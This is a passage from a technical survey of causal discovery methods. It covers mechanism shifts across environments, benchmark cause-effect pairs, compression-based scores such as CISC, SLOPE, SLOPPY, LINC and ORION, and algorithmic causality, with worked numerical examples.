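If both mechanisms differ between every pair of environments, the Mechanism Shift Score is the same for X → Y and Y → X. The direction may still be identifiable, because the causal mechanisms can change independently while the anticausal factors change together. Guo and colleagues simulated this case by drawing new values of θ and ψ for every environment, with only two observations in each. The share of correct answers approached 100% as they increased the number of environments from 100 to 4,000. So Reddy and Balasubramanian's point about mechanisms that all change holds for methods that count changes, but not for methods that compare how the mechanisms vary.

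Guo and colleagues' method needs a large number of environments. They simulated 10,000 for graphs with three variables and 100,000 for graphs with four, far more than most studies could collect. They note that a practical method should make better use of several observations per environment. The second stage of Huang and colleagues' method also uses the dependence between changing mechanisms, to orient the edges that its pooled tests leave undirected.

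The changes can also be dependent. For example, a hospital that receives more severe cases may adopt different treatments, so the distribution of severity and the distribution of outcomes given severity change together, even though severity is a cause of the outcome.

The share of mechanisms that change between environments also depends on the choice of variables. Perry and colleagues describe a range of models, from microscopic physics, where the laws never change, to very coarse descriptions, where unmeasured causes make every mechanism change. They expect sparse shifts between these extremes. If the shifts are not sparse, the researcher may therefore have left out an important variable.

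### Hidden common causes that shift

A hidden common cause can make a sparse change look dense. If it affects both X and Y and only its own distribution changes, one mechanism has changed in the full graph, but P(X), P(Y given X), P(Y) and P(X given Y) will generally all change. Both factorizations of the observed variables then have two changed factors, so counting changes does not favor either causal direction.

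The score can also favour an arrow that doesn't exist. Let X = 1 now mean that a barometer reads low and Y = 1 that a storm follows, and suppose the first two columns of the table describe two regions. Air pressure causes both the reading and the storm, and the barometer measures it perfectly. Low pressure is more common in the first region, but the probability of a storm given the reading is the same in both. One factor changes for X → Y and two change for Y → X, so the score favours the conclusion that barometer readings cause storms. The example violates the assumption that hidden common causes are constant within each environment, because air pressure varies from day to day in both regions. Someone with only the readings and the storm records couldn't detect this violation.

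Guo and colleagues exclude hidden common causes when they identify graphs, and they note that exchangeable data can't distinguish between different models with hidden common causes. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) describes a less restrictive approach by Claassen and Heskes, who keep the direct causal relations fixed but let the hidden common causes differ between environments.

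Reddy and Balasubramanian instead use shifts to detect hidden common causes. When such a cause shifts, the distributions of both its effects shift too, and one of their measures of confounding is based on this dependence. Another uses hard interventions on each variable, which set its value from outside. It takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(Y given X) and the distribution of Y when X is set, then does the same with the variables swapped. If X causes Y and they have no common cause, Y has the same distribution whether a value of X is observed or set, so the first divergence is zero. If both divergences are positive, the two variables have a common cause. The measure is 1 − exp(−d), where d is the smaller of the two divergences. Both measures need environments in which the right mechanisms changed, and Reddy and Balasubramanian assume sparse shifts to obtain them.

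## Tests on variable pairs with a known causal direction

Most methods for telling cause from effect work with a single data set, so they cannot use shifts between environments. To test these methods, researchers collect pairs of variables whose causal direction is known and count how often a method recovers it.

### The benchmark pairs

The best-known collection is the Tübingen cause–effect pairs. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* describes a version with 100 pairs from 37 data sets in fields such as meteorology, biology and economics. Later versions have 108 pairs. To be included, a pair needed at least a few hundred observations, a significant relationship between the variables, and a causal direction that was known or obvious from what the variables mean.

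Experiments to confirm the directions were mostly impossible, so Mooij and colleagues argued for each one separately, often with an imagined intervention. For example, surgery could change the length of an abalone, a kind of sea snail, without changing its age. But the dataset uses the number of rings in the shell as its measure of age, and changing the snail's size might change that number.

Seven of the pairs relate the age of abalone to their length, weight and similar measurements, and a method that gets one of these right will probably get the others right too. Each data set therefore has a total weight of 1, which its pairs share equally, so an abalone pair counts for 1/7. Accuracy is the weight of the correct answers divided by the total weight, and a pair the method leaves undecided counts as wrong. Suppose a method is right on all seven abalone pairs but wrong on the pair of sunspots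 and global temperature, which has a weight of 1. Its accuracy on these eight pairs is 50%, whereas it would be 88% if every pair counted equally.

The area under the ROC curve, or **AUC**, also depends on how confident a method's answers are. A method gives each pair a score, which is positive for X → Y, negative for Y → X, and further from zero when confidence is higher. The AUC is the probability that a random pair with true direction X → Y has a higher score than a random pair with true direction Y → X. Guessing gives 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, suppose two X → Y pairs score 9 and −1, and two Y → X pairs score −3 and 1. Two of the four signs are wrong, so the accuracy is 50%. But the X → Y pair has the higher score in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 75.

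Because real pairs are scarce, researchers also simulate them. Dhir and colleagues use three simulated collections. CE-Multi has linear and polynomial functions, with noise added or multiplied before or after the function is applied. CE-Net uses random neural networks, and CE-Gauss uses smooth functions drawn from Gaussian processes. A fourth collection, CE-Cha, comes from a public competition and mixes simulated and real pairs.

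### Compressing discrete data

Budhathoki and Vreeken (2017), in *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity*, compress discrete data with a method they call CISC. It describes each column by a table of probabilities, one for each possible value. Instead of stating the table first and the data afterwards, it uses a single code for both. A column of n observations with m possible values takes

−log₂(probability of the column under its best-fitting table) + log₂ R(m, n) bits.

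To calculate R(m, n), we take every possible column of that size, find the table that fits it best, and add up the probabilities each table gives its column. R is large when the tables can fit many different columns well, so log₂ R is the penalty for the model's flexibility. With two possible values, the penalty is 1.69 bits for four observations and 2.09 bits for eight.

To encode the effect, CISC splits the sample by the value of the cause, encodes each part separately and adds up the lengths. In the eight binary observations from the marginal-likelihood example, X splits 4 to 4 and Y splits 6 to 2. The best-fitting tables encode the data in 12 bits in either direction, and CISC adds a penalty for their flexibility. For X → Y, the penalty is 2.09 bits for X and 1.69 bits for each half of Y, so the total length is 17.46 bits. For Y → X, it is 2.09 bits for Y, then 1.92 and 1.32 bits for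 the two parts of X, which gives a total length of 17.32 bits. CISC therefore infers Y → X, whose description is shorter by a little over a tenth of a bit.

Encoding the data with the best-fitting tables always takes the same number of bits in both directions, because the tables multiply to the same joint table. Only the penalties for flexibility can differ. If every part of the split allows the same set of values, these penalties depend on how often each x-value and y-value occurs, but not on which values occur together. Shuffling one column would then destroy the relationship between the variables without changing CISC's result. The uniform priors in the marginal-likelihood example had the same property.

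CISC uses the difference between the two totals as its confidence. On 95 Tübingen pairs, it was right about 67% of the time overall, 80% on the 45% of pairs with the largest differences, and every time on the top 21. Several of those 21 pairs may come from the same data set, so the successes may not be independent.

Most of the Tübingen variables are continuous, and Budhathoki and Vreeken know of no way to group such values that provably preserves the causal relationship. They therefore treated every distinct number as a separate category, so CISC's result depends partly on the precision of the recorded values. If every x-value occurs only once and Y has just a few values, CISC favours Y as the cause, regardless of how the two are related.

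### Compressing continuous data

For continuous variables, *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression* (Marx and Vreeken, 2017) presents SLOPE, a method that fits a curve and then encodes its errors. SLOPE chooses among several types of function, including linear, quadratic, cubic, exponential and reciprocal ones. It uses some bits to encode the function's type and additional bits to encode the sign, digits and decimal point of each parameter. If SLOPE stores parameters to a precision of three digits, a parameter of 0.5 takes about 26 bits.

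SLOPE treats the errors, or residuals, as Gaussian noise. If n residuals have a standard deviation of σ and the data have a resolution of τ, they cost

(n/2) × (log₂(2πσ²) + 1/ln 2) − n log₂ τ bits.

Halving σ saves one bit per observation. With 1,000 observations, a parameter that takes 26 bits to encode is worth including if it reduces σ by about 2%. The residuals therefore make up most of the description, and the parameters matter mainly when two functions fit almost equally well.

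When one x-value occurs with many different y-values, SLOPE can also fit a local function to those y-values. It sorts them, spreads them evenly over a fixed interval and looks for a pattern, such as equal spacing. It keeps local functions only if they shorten the total description, and all of them must be of the same type.

SLOPE uses −log₂ τ bits per observation to describe the supposed cause, whatever its distribution, so patterns in the cause don't affect the total description length. It then divides the total for each direction by the number of bits needed to describe both columns separately. Suppose each column takes 10,000 bits alone, Y given X takes 6,000 and X given Y takes 6,400. The scores are 16,000/20,000 = 0.80 for X → Y and 16,400/20,000 = 0.82 for Y → X. SLOPE infers X → Y because its score is lower, with a confidence of 0.02, the difference between the two scores.

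Marx and Vreeken also provide a significance test. If the data come from the distribution behind one code, the probability that another code is shorter by k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Their null hypothesis is the direction with the longer code, so even a difference of 20 bits would be highly significant. But rejecting one model doesn't show that the other is right, since both may be wrong. On the Tübingen pairs, SLOPE reached a weighted accuracy of 82%, against at most about 70% for earlier methods. Its accuracy was 85% among the 83 pairs with significant results, so significant answers were wrong far more often than one might expect from the test's probabilities.

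### Comparing regression errors

*Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors* (Blöbaum, Janzing and colleagues, 2018) presents a simpler method, RECI, which leaves out the description length of the function. RECI scales both variables to run from 0 to 1, predicts each from the other, and chooses the direction with the smaller squared error.

To see why this can work, suppose X is uniform and Y = f(X) plus a little noise, where f has a slope of 1/2 over two thirds of X's range and a slope of 2 over the rest. When Y is predicted from X, the only error is the noise. When X is predicted from Y, the error is twice the noise where the slope is 1/2 and half the noise where the slope is 2. The average squared error is 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 2.75 times as large as in the causal direction.

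The result depends on how the x-values are spread over the curve. If 90% lay on the steep part, the ratio would be 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.625, and RECI would give the wrong direction. RECI therefore requires the distribution of the cause to be unrelated to the slope of the function, which is a form of the independence of mechanisms. It also requires low noise, and it can't identify the direction when f is linear.

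RECI has no protection against overfitting, because a sufficiently flexible function can make the error small in either direction. Marx and Vreeken (2019), in *Identifiability of Cause and Effect using Regularized Regression*, add a fixed cost per parameter. Their method, SLOPPY, minimises

n × log(mean squared error) + c × (number of parameters),

where c is 2 under the Akaike criterion (AIC) and log n under the Bayesian criterion (BIC). Its confidence is 1 minus the ratio of the lower score to the higher one. Marx and Vreeken prove that the score identifies the direction of nonlinear relationships as the noise shrinks to zero, if the best anticausal function needs at least as many parameters as the causal one. They can't prove this assumption in general, but they point out that inverting a low-degree polynomial never reduces the number of parameters, and that some elementary functions,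 such as x + sin x, have no elementary inverse.

They used BIC for the simulated data but switched to AIC for the Tübingen pairs, because BIC mostly selected linear functions there. Once both variables have a variance of 1, linear regression leaves the same error in both directions, so the two directions would have tied on those pairs. The switch was reasonable, but they made it after seeing how BIC behaved on the benchmark, so the Tübingen result isn't a fully independent test.

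### How the rankings change

Dhir and colleagues compare ten methods by AUC. Besides the methods above, the table includes LiNGAM, which assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise, and the post-nonlinear model, which adds noise and then applies another function to the result. CGNN uses neural networks to generate the data in each direction. CDCI selects the direction in which the conditional distribution changes least from one input value to another.

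| Method | Tübingen | CE-Cha | CE-Multi | CE-Net | CE-Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhir and colleagues | 78.3 | 81.9 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 89.3 |
| CGNN | 76.6 | 76.2 | 94.7 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Post-nonlinear | 73.8 | 78.6 | 51.7 | 75.6 | 84.7 |
| Stegle and colleagues | 70.6 | 71.5 | 73.8 | 88.1 | 90.2 |
| RECI | 70.5 | 59.0 | 94.7 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| SLOPPY | 65.3 | 60.1 | 95.7 | 79.3 | 71.4 |
| Additive noise | 63.9 | 43.7 | 25.5 | 87.8 | 90.7 |
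| Information-geometric (IGCI) | 63.1 | 55.6 | 77.8 | 57.4 | 16.0 |
| CDCI (best of five versions) | 58.7 | 72.2 | 96.0 | 94.3 | 91.8 |
| LiNGAM | 31.1 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 3.3 | 72.2 |

The additive-noise method does very well on CE-Gauss and far worse than guessing on CE-Multi, where much of the noise isn't additive. SLOPPY comes third on CE-Multi but eighth on CE-Gauss. LiNGAM scores 3.3 on CE-Net, which means it is almost always wrong. Results on simulated pairs therefore depend heavily on how closely the simulator matches a method's assumptions.

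The Bayesian model of Dhir and colleagues comes first on every collection except CE-Gauss. That exception is somewhat surprising, because the CE-Gauss pairs come from random smooth functions much like those in the model's prior. Dhir and colleagues reran SLOPPY's code and kept the better of AIC and BIC, which gave SLOPPY an advantage. It still did worse on the Tübingen pairs than RECI, which has no penalty for parameters.

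The gaps on the Tübingen pairs are small relative to the uncertainty. CGNN is less than two points behind the best method, and Mooij and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of an AUC on these pairs at about five points. Implementation also matters, since their version of the additive-noise method had an AUC of 74, not 63.9. SLOPE's 82% is a weighted accuracy, so we can't compare it with any number in the table.

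Not all more recent methods score higher. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) uses a likelihood-ratio test that can leave a pair undecided, and reports getting the direction right for about 70% of the Tübingen pairs it decides. *Causal Discovery and Classification Using Lempel-Ziv Complexity* (2024) uses a general-purpose measure of compressibility related to the one used in zip files. Its accuracy on 104 pairs was 50.8%, no better than chance, so compression alone isn't enough to find the causal direction if the compressor doesn't suit the data.

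### Few pairs, chosen by hand

Mooij and colleagues count only 37 pairs after weighting. If these were independent, guessing would give an accuracy of 50% with a standard error of about 8 points. The 63% accuracy of their original additive-noise method is then only about 1.5 standard errors above chance. They estimate that, after correcting for having compared 37 methods, an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 weighted pairs to be significant. SLOPE's 82% is almost four standard errors above chance, which is much stronger evidence, although the benchmark was already public when Marx and Vreeken designed the method.

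The pairs also aren't a random sample of causal relationships, because someone had to be sure which variable was the cause. Age is the cause in 19 of the 100 pairs, and many other causes are times, places or altitudes. Variables like these may have distinctive distributions simply because of what they are or how people record them. Day of the year, for example, is spread almost evenly over its range.

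Two results suggest that methods benefit from this. One of the best versions of IGCI on the real pairs just picks as the cause the variable with the larger standard deviation relative to its range, without looking at how the two variables are related. It did poorly on simulated data. Dhir and colleagues also tested parts of their own model separately:

| Part of the model used | Tübingen | CE-Cha | CE-Multi | CE-Net | CE-Gauss |
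|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect given cause | 78.3 | 81.9 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 89.3 |
| Effect given cause only | 36.2 | 61.5 | 89.7 | 70.3 | 21.7 |
| Cause only | 75.7 | 44.5 | 23.3 | 42.6 | 83.1 |

They conclude that modelling the whole joint distribution is crucial, and the results on the other collections mostly support this. On the Tübingen pairs, however, picking as the cause whichever column is easier to describe by itself gives an AUC of 75.7, almost as high as the full model's. This doesn't contradict the claim that the causal factorization is shortest, because that factorization includes the distribution of the cause. But a method that doesn't use P(effect given cause) can't test whether the two mechanisms are independent, so a high score on these pairs is weaker support for the principle than it seems.

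### Unmeasured common causes

The scoring assumes that one variable causes the other and that nothing else affects both. Many real pairs probably violate the second assumption. For example, latitude affects both altitude and temperature. In the collection's data on countries, national wealth plausibly affects both access to drinking water and infant mortality.

*Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Linear Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models* (2023) sorts 99 Tübingen pairs into three groups: those that fit a linear model without a hidden common cause, those that fit a linear model only with one, and those that may need a nonlinear model. For the second group, a hidden common cause is a reasonable alternative to the usual assumption that there is none. The fit doesn't prove that one exists, since a nonlinear relationship might explain the same data.

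In one of their simulated collections, Mooij and colleagues added a hidden common cause about as strong as the direct effect, and the additive-noise method still did reasonably well. This shows that the method can tolerate such a cause when one variable affects the other. They don't claim that it can recognise pairs, such as storks and births, in which neither variable affects the other.

### Scale, noise and the choice of functions

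Regression errors, like small differences in description length, depend on the units, so methods that compare errors have to rescale the variables first. Scaling by range and scaling by standard deviation can give different answers, because one extreme value stretches the range and squeezes the other observations together.

IGCI is especially sensitive to this choice. When Mooij and colleagues scaled the variables by standard deviation, which amounts to comparing them with a Gaussian, the accuracy of its versions ranged from below chance on their standard simulated collection to over 90% on the one with nearly Gaussian causes. IGCI is also sensitive to tiny changes in the data. When they scaled the real pairs by range, the original versions fell to chance accuracy after the addition of noise with a standard deviation one billionth of the variable's own, which is half a micrometre for altitudes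 with a standard deviation of 500 metres.

Rounding helps to explain this. One version of IGCI estimates the slope between neighbouring points and has to skip points with identical x-values. After the noise is added, two stations both recorded at 300 metres differ by a tiny amount, so the estimated slope between them can be enormous. Mooij and colleagues say they don't fully understand IGCI's behaviour, including why some versions do better than chance on the real pairs.

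Accuracy depends on the pattern of the noise as well as its size. SLOPPY got every pair right in two simulated collections with additive noise, but it did poorly when the function was S-shaped and the spread of the noise varied with the cause. Marx and Vreeken later studied this kind of noise with Xu and Mian in *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Presence of Heteroscedastic Noise* (2022).

Dhir and colleagues point out a more basic difficulty with counting parameters, which is that the count depends on how we write the model. Suppose Y is an exponential function of X with a little noise. If a method's list of functions includes exponentials but not logarithms, predicting Y takes two or three parameters, while predicting X takes a long polynomial. If the list includes logarithms but not exponentials, predicting X is simpler for the same data. SLOPPY's list includes both, which removes this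 particular bias, but with any finite list, some functions need few parameters while their inverses need many. The choice of programming language has a similar effect on Kolmogorov complexity, but changes it by at most an additive constant. A method with a fixed list has no such limit, because approximating a missing function more closely can take ever more parameters.

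## Compressing data from several environments

The codes in the benchmark tests describe one data set at a time. With data from several environments, a compressor can also save bits by storing a mechanism once and reusing it, but it has to identify which mechanisms the environments share. If only a few mechanisms change between environments, the causal factorization should leave more to reuse than a non-causal one.

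Suppose two countries have 100 weather stations each, with 50 at high altitude in the first country and 40 in the second. Describing which stations are high takes 198.6 bits with one shared proportion, 45%, and 197.1 bits with a separate proportion for each country. Storing the second proportion takes about 3 more bits, so the shorter description uses the same P(altitude) for both countries. If both countries had 1,000 stations in the same proportions, separate numbers would save 14.6 bits and add about 5, so the shorter description would have a separate mechanism for each country. A mechanism is therefore "shared" when any difference between environments is too small, given the available data, to make separate versions worth storing.

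### Causality as a property of a program

Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, build a theory of causality on this kind of saving. They imagine data on physical health and sleep quality from several countries. One program could store a single table for both variables, a second P(health) and P(sleep given health), and a third P(sleep) and P(health given sleep). All three can compute the same probabilities, but they differ in length.

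Wendong and colleagues select the program that gives the shortest description of the data and derive causal claims from it. X **algorithmically causes** Y if the selected program computes the probability of Y from X and contains no step in the opposite direction. Causality is therefore a property of the selected program, and they accept that their setting has no well-defined true graph to recover. But they don't have to assume a particular form for the mechanisms or know which variables changed between environments.

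The programs work in three steps. The first stores raw mechanisms with open slots, such as "something falls at 9.8 m/s²". The second fills the slots, for example with an apple in Europe or an iron ball in Asia. The third multiplies the probabilities that apply to a given observation. Gravity differs slightly between Europe and Asia, but a second value is worth storing only if it reduces the total code length.

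A program's fit to the data doesn't show whether it reuses any of its parts. Suppose one program stores a neural network for the first environment and refers back to it for the second, while another computes the same function with one large network that takes the environment as an input. Their outputs are identical, so they have the same **cross-entropy** (the average number of bits per observation needed to encode the data using a program's probabilities) and can be distinguished only by their length.

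### A computable bound

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so Wendong and colleagues replace it with **finite codebook complexity**. A sender first transmits a program that fixes a codebook, which assigns a binary codeword to every possible observation, and then transmits the codewords for the actual data. The receiver has to know where the program ends, and the simple way they mark this doubles its cost. This gives the bound

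Kolmogorov complexity of the data ≤ 2 × (length of the program) + (length of the codewords) + a constant,

where the sender picks the program that makes the right-hand side smallest.

The programs must come from a restricted list, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts and produces a valid codebook. But the list must still contain a program for every distribution at the chosen precision. Wendong and colleagues see this coverage as the main difference from the usual approach, which rules out some distributions in advance.

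Because of this restriction, finite codebook complexity, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, can change by more than a constant when the machine changes. For instance, if the list contains only complete tables of the joint distribution, every program has the same length. The shortest description is then the one with the highest likelihood, and compression does not favor one factorization over another.

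### Two propositions about particular encodings

The first proposition uses an encoding that stores each mechanism as an uncompressed table. The proposition assumes that the mechanism for one variable, X₁, changes between environments and depends on only some of the other variables. The joint distribution of the other variables stays fixed. As the number of variables or the number of values per variable grows, the factorized program becomes negligibly short compared with a table of everything.

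For example, with ten environments and three variables that have 16 values each, where X₁ depends only on X₂, the full table has 10 × 16³ = 40,960 entries. The causal factorization has 2,816: 2,560 for the ten versions of P(X₁ given X₂) and 256 for the shared P(X₂, X₃). These entries need about twice the precision, which barely affects the comparison.

If the arrow between X₁ and X₂ is reversed, the program needs ten versions of P(X₁), ten versions of P(X₂ given X₁) and one P(X₃ given X₂). These take 2,976 entries, only 6% more than the causal factorization. Nearly all of the reduction in entries comes from the missing arrow between X₁ and X₃, which independence tests could also find. The proposition compares a factorization with no factorization, so it doesn't show that the causal direction gives a shorter description than the reverse.

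The second proposition concerns the cost of assigning mechanisms to environments. Suppose a program has a library of M mechanisms and N places to use them. It can pick from the whole library at each place, which costs N log₂ M bits. Or it can first pick k mechanisms and then assign only those to the N places, which costs

log₂ (number of ways to choose k of M) + log₂ (number of ways to assign all k to N places) + log₂ k.

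For a library of 18 mechanisms and ten environments, the first method always costs 41.7 bits. The cost of the second depends on k:

| Different mechanisms used | Bits to choose and assign them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 33.2 |
| 6 | 40.7 |
| 7 | 42.6 |

Wendong and colleagues prove that the second method is shorter when k is small compared with N and less than half of M, and that its advantage shrinks as k grows. They take this to show that the factorization with the sparsest shifts compresses best. But the proof compares two ways of writing down an assignment, so it supports X → Y over Y → X only if we also assume that the causal direction needs fewer different mechanisms.

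### Two simulations

The first simulation has ten environments with ten observations each. X takes whole values from 0 to 17 and follows a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts) whose mean varies between environments. Y is Gaussian with mean X and variance 1 in every environment. The program is given P(Y | X) and must choose among 18 possible means for X, of which the true process uses 2, 4 or 7.

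When Wendong and colleagues minimised only the length of the codewords, they usually recovered the true number of mechanisms but sometimes chose too many. Minimising the total length favoured fewer mechanisms. When there were seven true mechanisms, the number chosen rose as they added observations.

The table of description lengths shows why. Two of the seven true means are 12 and 14. If we ignore the cap at 17, replacing both with 13 lengthens the codewords by about 1.1 bits on average when each environment has ten observations. Going from seven mechanisms to six saves 1.9 bits, or 3.7 after the doubling, so the merged version is shorter. With 100 observations per environment, merging would add about 11 bits to the codewords, and the program would keep both means. The simulation includes only programs in which X causes Y, so it tests the grouping of environments but not the causal direction.

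The second simulation does allow both directions. It has five environments, again with ten observations each, in which Y = aX plus Gaussian noise. As in Hoover's example, a linear Gaussian model fits each environment equally well in either direction. The causal description needs eight different parameter values: three variances for X, three slopes and two noise variances. The reverse models, derived from the same settings, need eleven: four variances for Y, four slopes and three noise variances.

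The total code length was again shortest with fewer numbers than the true eight. Wendong and colleagues ran the simulation five times, enough to illustrate the trade-off but too few to estimate how often the shorter program has the true direction.

### Grouping environments by mechanism

Jilles Vreeken's group, which also developed SLOPE and SLOPPY, has turned the same idea into practical methods. *Discovering Invariant and Changing Mechanisms from Data* (Mameche, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2022) introduces Vario, a method for finding the causes of a single variable Y. Vario predicts Y from a set of variables using functions of a fixed parametric form, and accepts the set as causes if these functions have short descriptions in all environments.

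Its successor, LINC, which Mameche, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken present in *Learning Causal Models under Independent Changes* (2023), drops this restriction and searches for a whole graph. For each variable, LINC sorts the environments into groups and fits one function per group, a Gaussian process that predicts the variable from its causes. Each function f adds

−log P(effect given causes) + ‖f‖² + ½ log det(K/σ² + I)

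to the score. The first term measures how badly the function fits, and the second how rough it is. The third depends on the noise level σ² and on K, a matrix of similarities between the observed inputs, and is larger when the inputs are more varied. LINC chooses the graph and the groups with the smallest total.

Suppose X causes Y by the same mechanism in four environments and by a different one in a fifth. The shortest description of Y given X uses two functions, because one function would fit badly and a third would add complexity for little gain. This remains true even if the distribution of X differs in all five environments. A model that predicts X from Y may then need five functions, which makes the total description longer.

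Mameche and colleagues prove that LINC finds the correct Markov equivalence class and groups if every cause has some effect, the noise is additive and there are no hidden common causes. If the mechanisms also change independently of one another, it finds every causal direction as the number of environments grows without limit. They also bound the probability of success for a finite number of environments, but the bound applies only above a minimum number that depends on how often the rarest version of any mechanism occurs. The minimum is six environments if every mechanism has two equally common versions, and 461 if the rarest version occurs in a tenth of environments. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate a probability.

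In their main simulation, they used graphs of six variables and five environments with 500 observations each, and changed two mechanisms per environment. They gave every method the correct Markov equivalence class, so the test covered only the edge directions that the class leaves undetermined. LINC did better than Perry and colleagues' Mechanism Shift Score and an older linear method that also counts changes, especially with few environments. It also did well when every mechanism changed, where counting changes doesn't help.

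LINC also outperformed its competitors when nothing changed between environments. Its code assumes additive noise, which can be enough to identify the causal direction from a single data set, so these simulations can't show how much of its success comes from reusing mechanisms.

On the immune-cell protein data that Perry and colleagues used, LINC matched the published direction for 14 of 17 connections, and the Mechanism Shift Score matched 12. This is a difference of two connections in one network, and the published directions are uncertain.

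The number of possible groupings limits the method. Five environments can be grouped in 52 ways and ten in 115,975, so for larger problems Mameche and colleagues suggest comparing environments in pairs and clustering them. *SPACETIME* (Mameche, Cornanguer and colleagues, 2025) extends the score to time series in which the moments of change are unknown. Its algorithm looks for times when its current functions start to predict badly, groups the periods between those times by mechanism, updates the graph and repeats. Mameche, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2024) address the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. They use the mechanism changes of the observed variables to detect which sets of variables share a hidden cause.

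### One graph, separate functions

*Information-Theoretic Causal Discovery and Intervention Detection over Multiple Environments* (Mian, Kamp and Vreeken, 2023) considers hospitals that each see only a few patients with a rare disease. The hospitals have different patients and equipment, and one may have a faulty diagnostic device that nobody has noticed. The aim is to find the causal graph the hospitals share and where individual hospitals depart from it.

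The ORION method stores the shared graph once. For each environment, it lists the variables that have lost some or all of their causes. With ten variables, recording that one of them has lost one of its two causes takes about 8.6 bits. ORION also stores a function for each variable in each environment, built from pieces that bend at chosen points, and encodes the remaining errors as Gaussian noise.

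The search starts with no arrows and adds the one that saves the most bits compared with its reversal. The arrow is encoded only once, but each environment has its own function, which is encoded separately. If adding the arrow doesn't shorten the description of the data from some environment, ORION records an intervention there. A second phase removes arrows that have become redundant.

Unlike LINC, ORION stores a separate function for every environment even if the mechanism hasn't changed, so an invariant mechanism doesn't shorten the description or provide evidence of causal direction. Mian and colleagues prove that the true graph has the shortest description as the sample grows, provided that the noise is very small wherever the Markov equivalence class doesn't determine an edge's direction. The proof relies on Marx and Vreeken's result for SLOPPY, which concerns a single data set.

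ORION was tested on simulated graphs of ten variables, with every data set drawn from the same distribution. Its learned graphs gave the wrong effect of an intervention for 45% of variable pairs with three data sets and 43% with nine, compared with 58% and 52% for LiNGAM. A separate test measured how well each method identified which variables had been intervened on. ORION's F1 score, which combines missed targets and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.63, about twice LiNGAM's.

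### What identifies the direction

Wendong and colleagues dispute the theory behind this group's methods. They prove that if a class of models is identifiable, the true graph is the only one that minimises cross-entropy. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood would find it without penalising model length. They conclude that guarantees such as those for SLOPPY, Vario and LINC come from minimum cross-entropy, and that bounding Kolmogorov complexity doesn't make the graph identifiable.

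This is a fair description of a nonlinear model with additive noise, where the wrong direction usually can't fit even one environment. In linear Gaussian environments, however, both directions fit equally well, so their cross-entropy is the same and only the number of stored mechanisms can make one description shorter. In the simulation with five environments, the reverse model needs three extra numbers.

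Wendong and colleagues say that their own preference disappears with infinite data, because the codewords then dominate the total and any program with the right probabilities is as good as any other. This is true of the average length per observation, but the difference in total bits needn't disappear. Each number takes about ½ log₂ n bits, so three extra numbers add about 20 bits when each environment has 10,000 observations. That is a tiny share of the total, but a rule that always selects the shorter description would still select the eight numbers over the eleven.

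The true direction gives the shorter description only if its model needs fewer distinct numbers, and a coincidence can reduce that advantage. In the simulation, the reverse noise variance happens to be 36/13 in both the third and fourth environments, so the reverse model needs eleven numbers instead of twelve. LINC's theorem relies on independent changes across a growing number of environments to make such coincidences unimportant. Wendong and colleagues are therefore right that the guarantee comes from assumptions, but in this case description length can distinguish the two causal directions, which cross-entropy can't do.

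The direction in their simulation is also unidentifiable only because they assume so little. Between the fourth and fifth environments, the variance of X rises from 9 to 25 and nothing else in the causal model changes, while both factors of the reverse model change. Perry and colleagues would infer X → Y because fewer factors change in that direction. They assume that all environments have the same graph. Wendong and colleagues regard this as a strong restriction on the models, since each new environment could in principle come from unrelated mechanisms.

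A stronger assumption can make up for having few environments. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, assume that the causal relations contain no loops and stay the same across environments (for example, that the minimum wage affects employment in the same way in different regions). They show that two auxiliary environments are then enough to infer the causal graph for arbitrary nonlinear mechanisms. Their identifiability result does not depend on a measure of description length.

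A second objection concerns Marx and Vreeken's link between two-part codes and the shortest-description postulate. Wendong and colleagues argue that neither principle implies the other, since only the two-part code describes the data. For example, let X have variance σ², and let Y be X plus noise of the same variance. The two mechanisms share σ², so X → Y violates the postulate. A two-part code can still select X → Y, because the only criterion is which available description is shortest.

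The objection shows that a two-part code, unlike the postulate, cannot reject all graphs at once. It is a weaker objection to using the code to rank two causal directions, because under Marx and Vreeken's theorem the data add the same expected number of bits to both.

Wendong and colleagues consider algorithmic causality useful where nobody knows which variables changed or which variable marks the environment, as in the text used to train language models. They don't offer it as a replacement for experiments. They suggest that a large but finite model trained on much of the internet has to compress it, and may therefore learn reusable mechanisms. By their own argument, however, the training objective, cross-entropy, can't guarantee this, because it is the same for a program that reuses a mechanism and one that doesn't. They leave open whether language models do reuse mechanisms.

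## Experiments on how fast causal models adapt

Two factorizations that fit a fixed data set equally well have the same cross-entropy on it, so a learner needs some other signal to find the causal one. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, proposed using how fast a model adapts after a distribution shift. If the shift changes only a few mechanisms, a model built on the causal factorization should have little to relearn.

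### Two models and a shift in the cause

Suppose X causes Y and each takes K values. One model stores P(X) and P(Y given X), and the other stores P(Y) and P(X given Y). Bengio and colleagues fitted both to a large sample from one distribution. They then replaced P(X) with a new random distribution, kept P(Y given X), and updated both models with gradient steps on a few new examples. Each step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the latest examples more probable. Neither model was given information about what had changed.

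They ran this 10,000 times with K = 10, using 100 starting distributions and 100 shifts of each. The two models started with the same log-likelihood on the new distribution and eventually converged to the same value. In between, the causal model had the higher log-likelihood, and the gap was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples.

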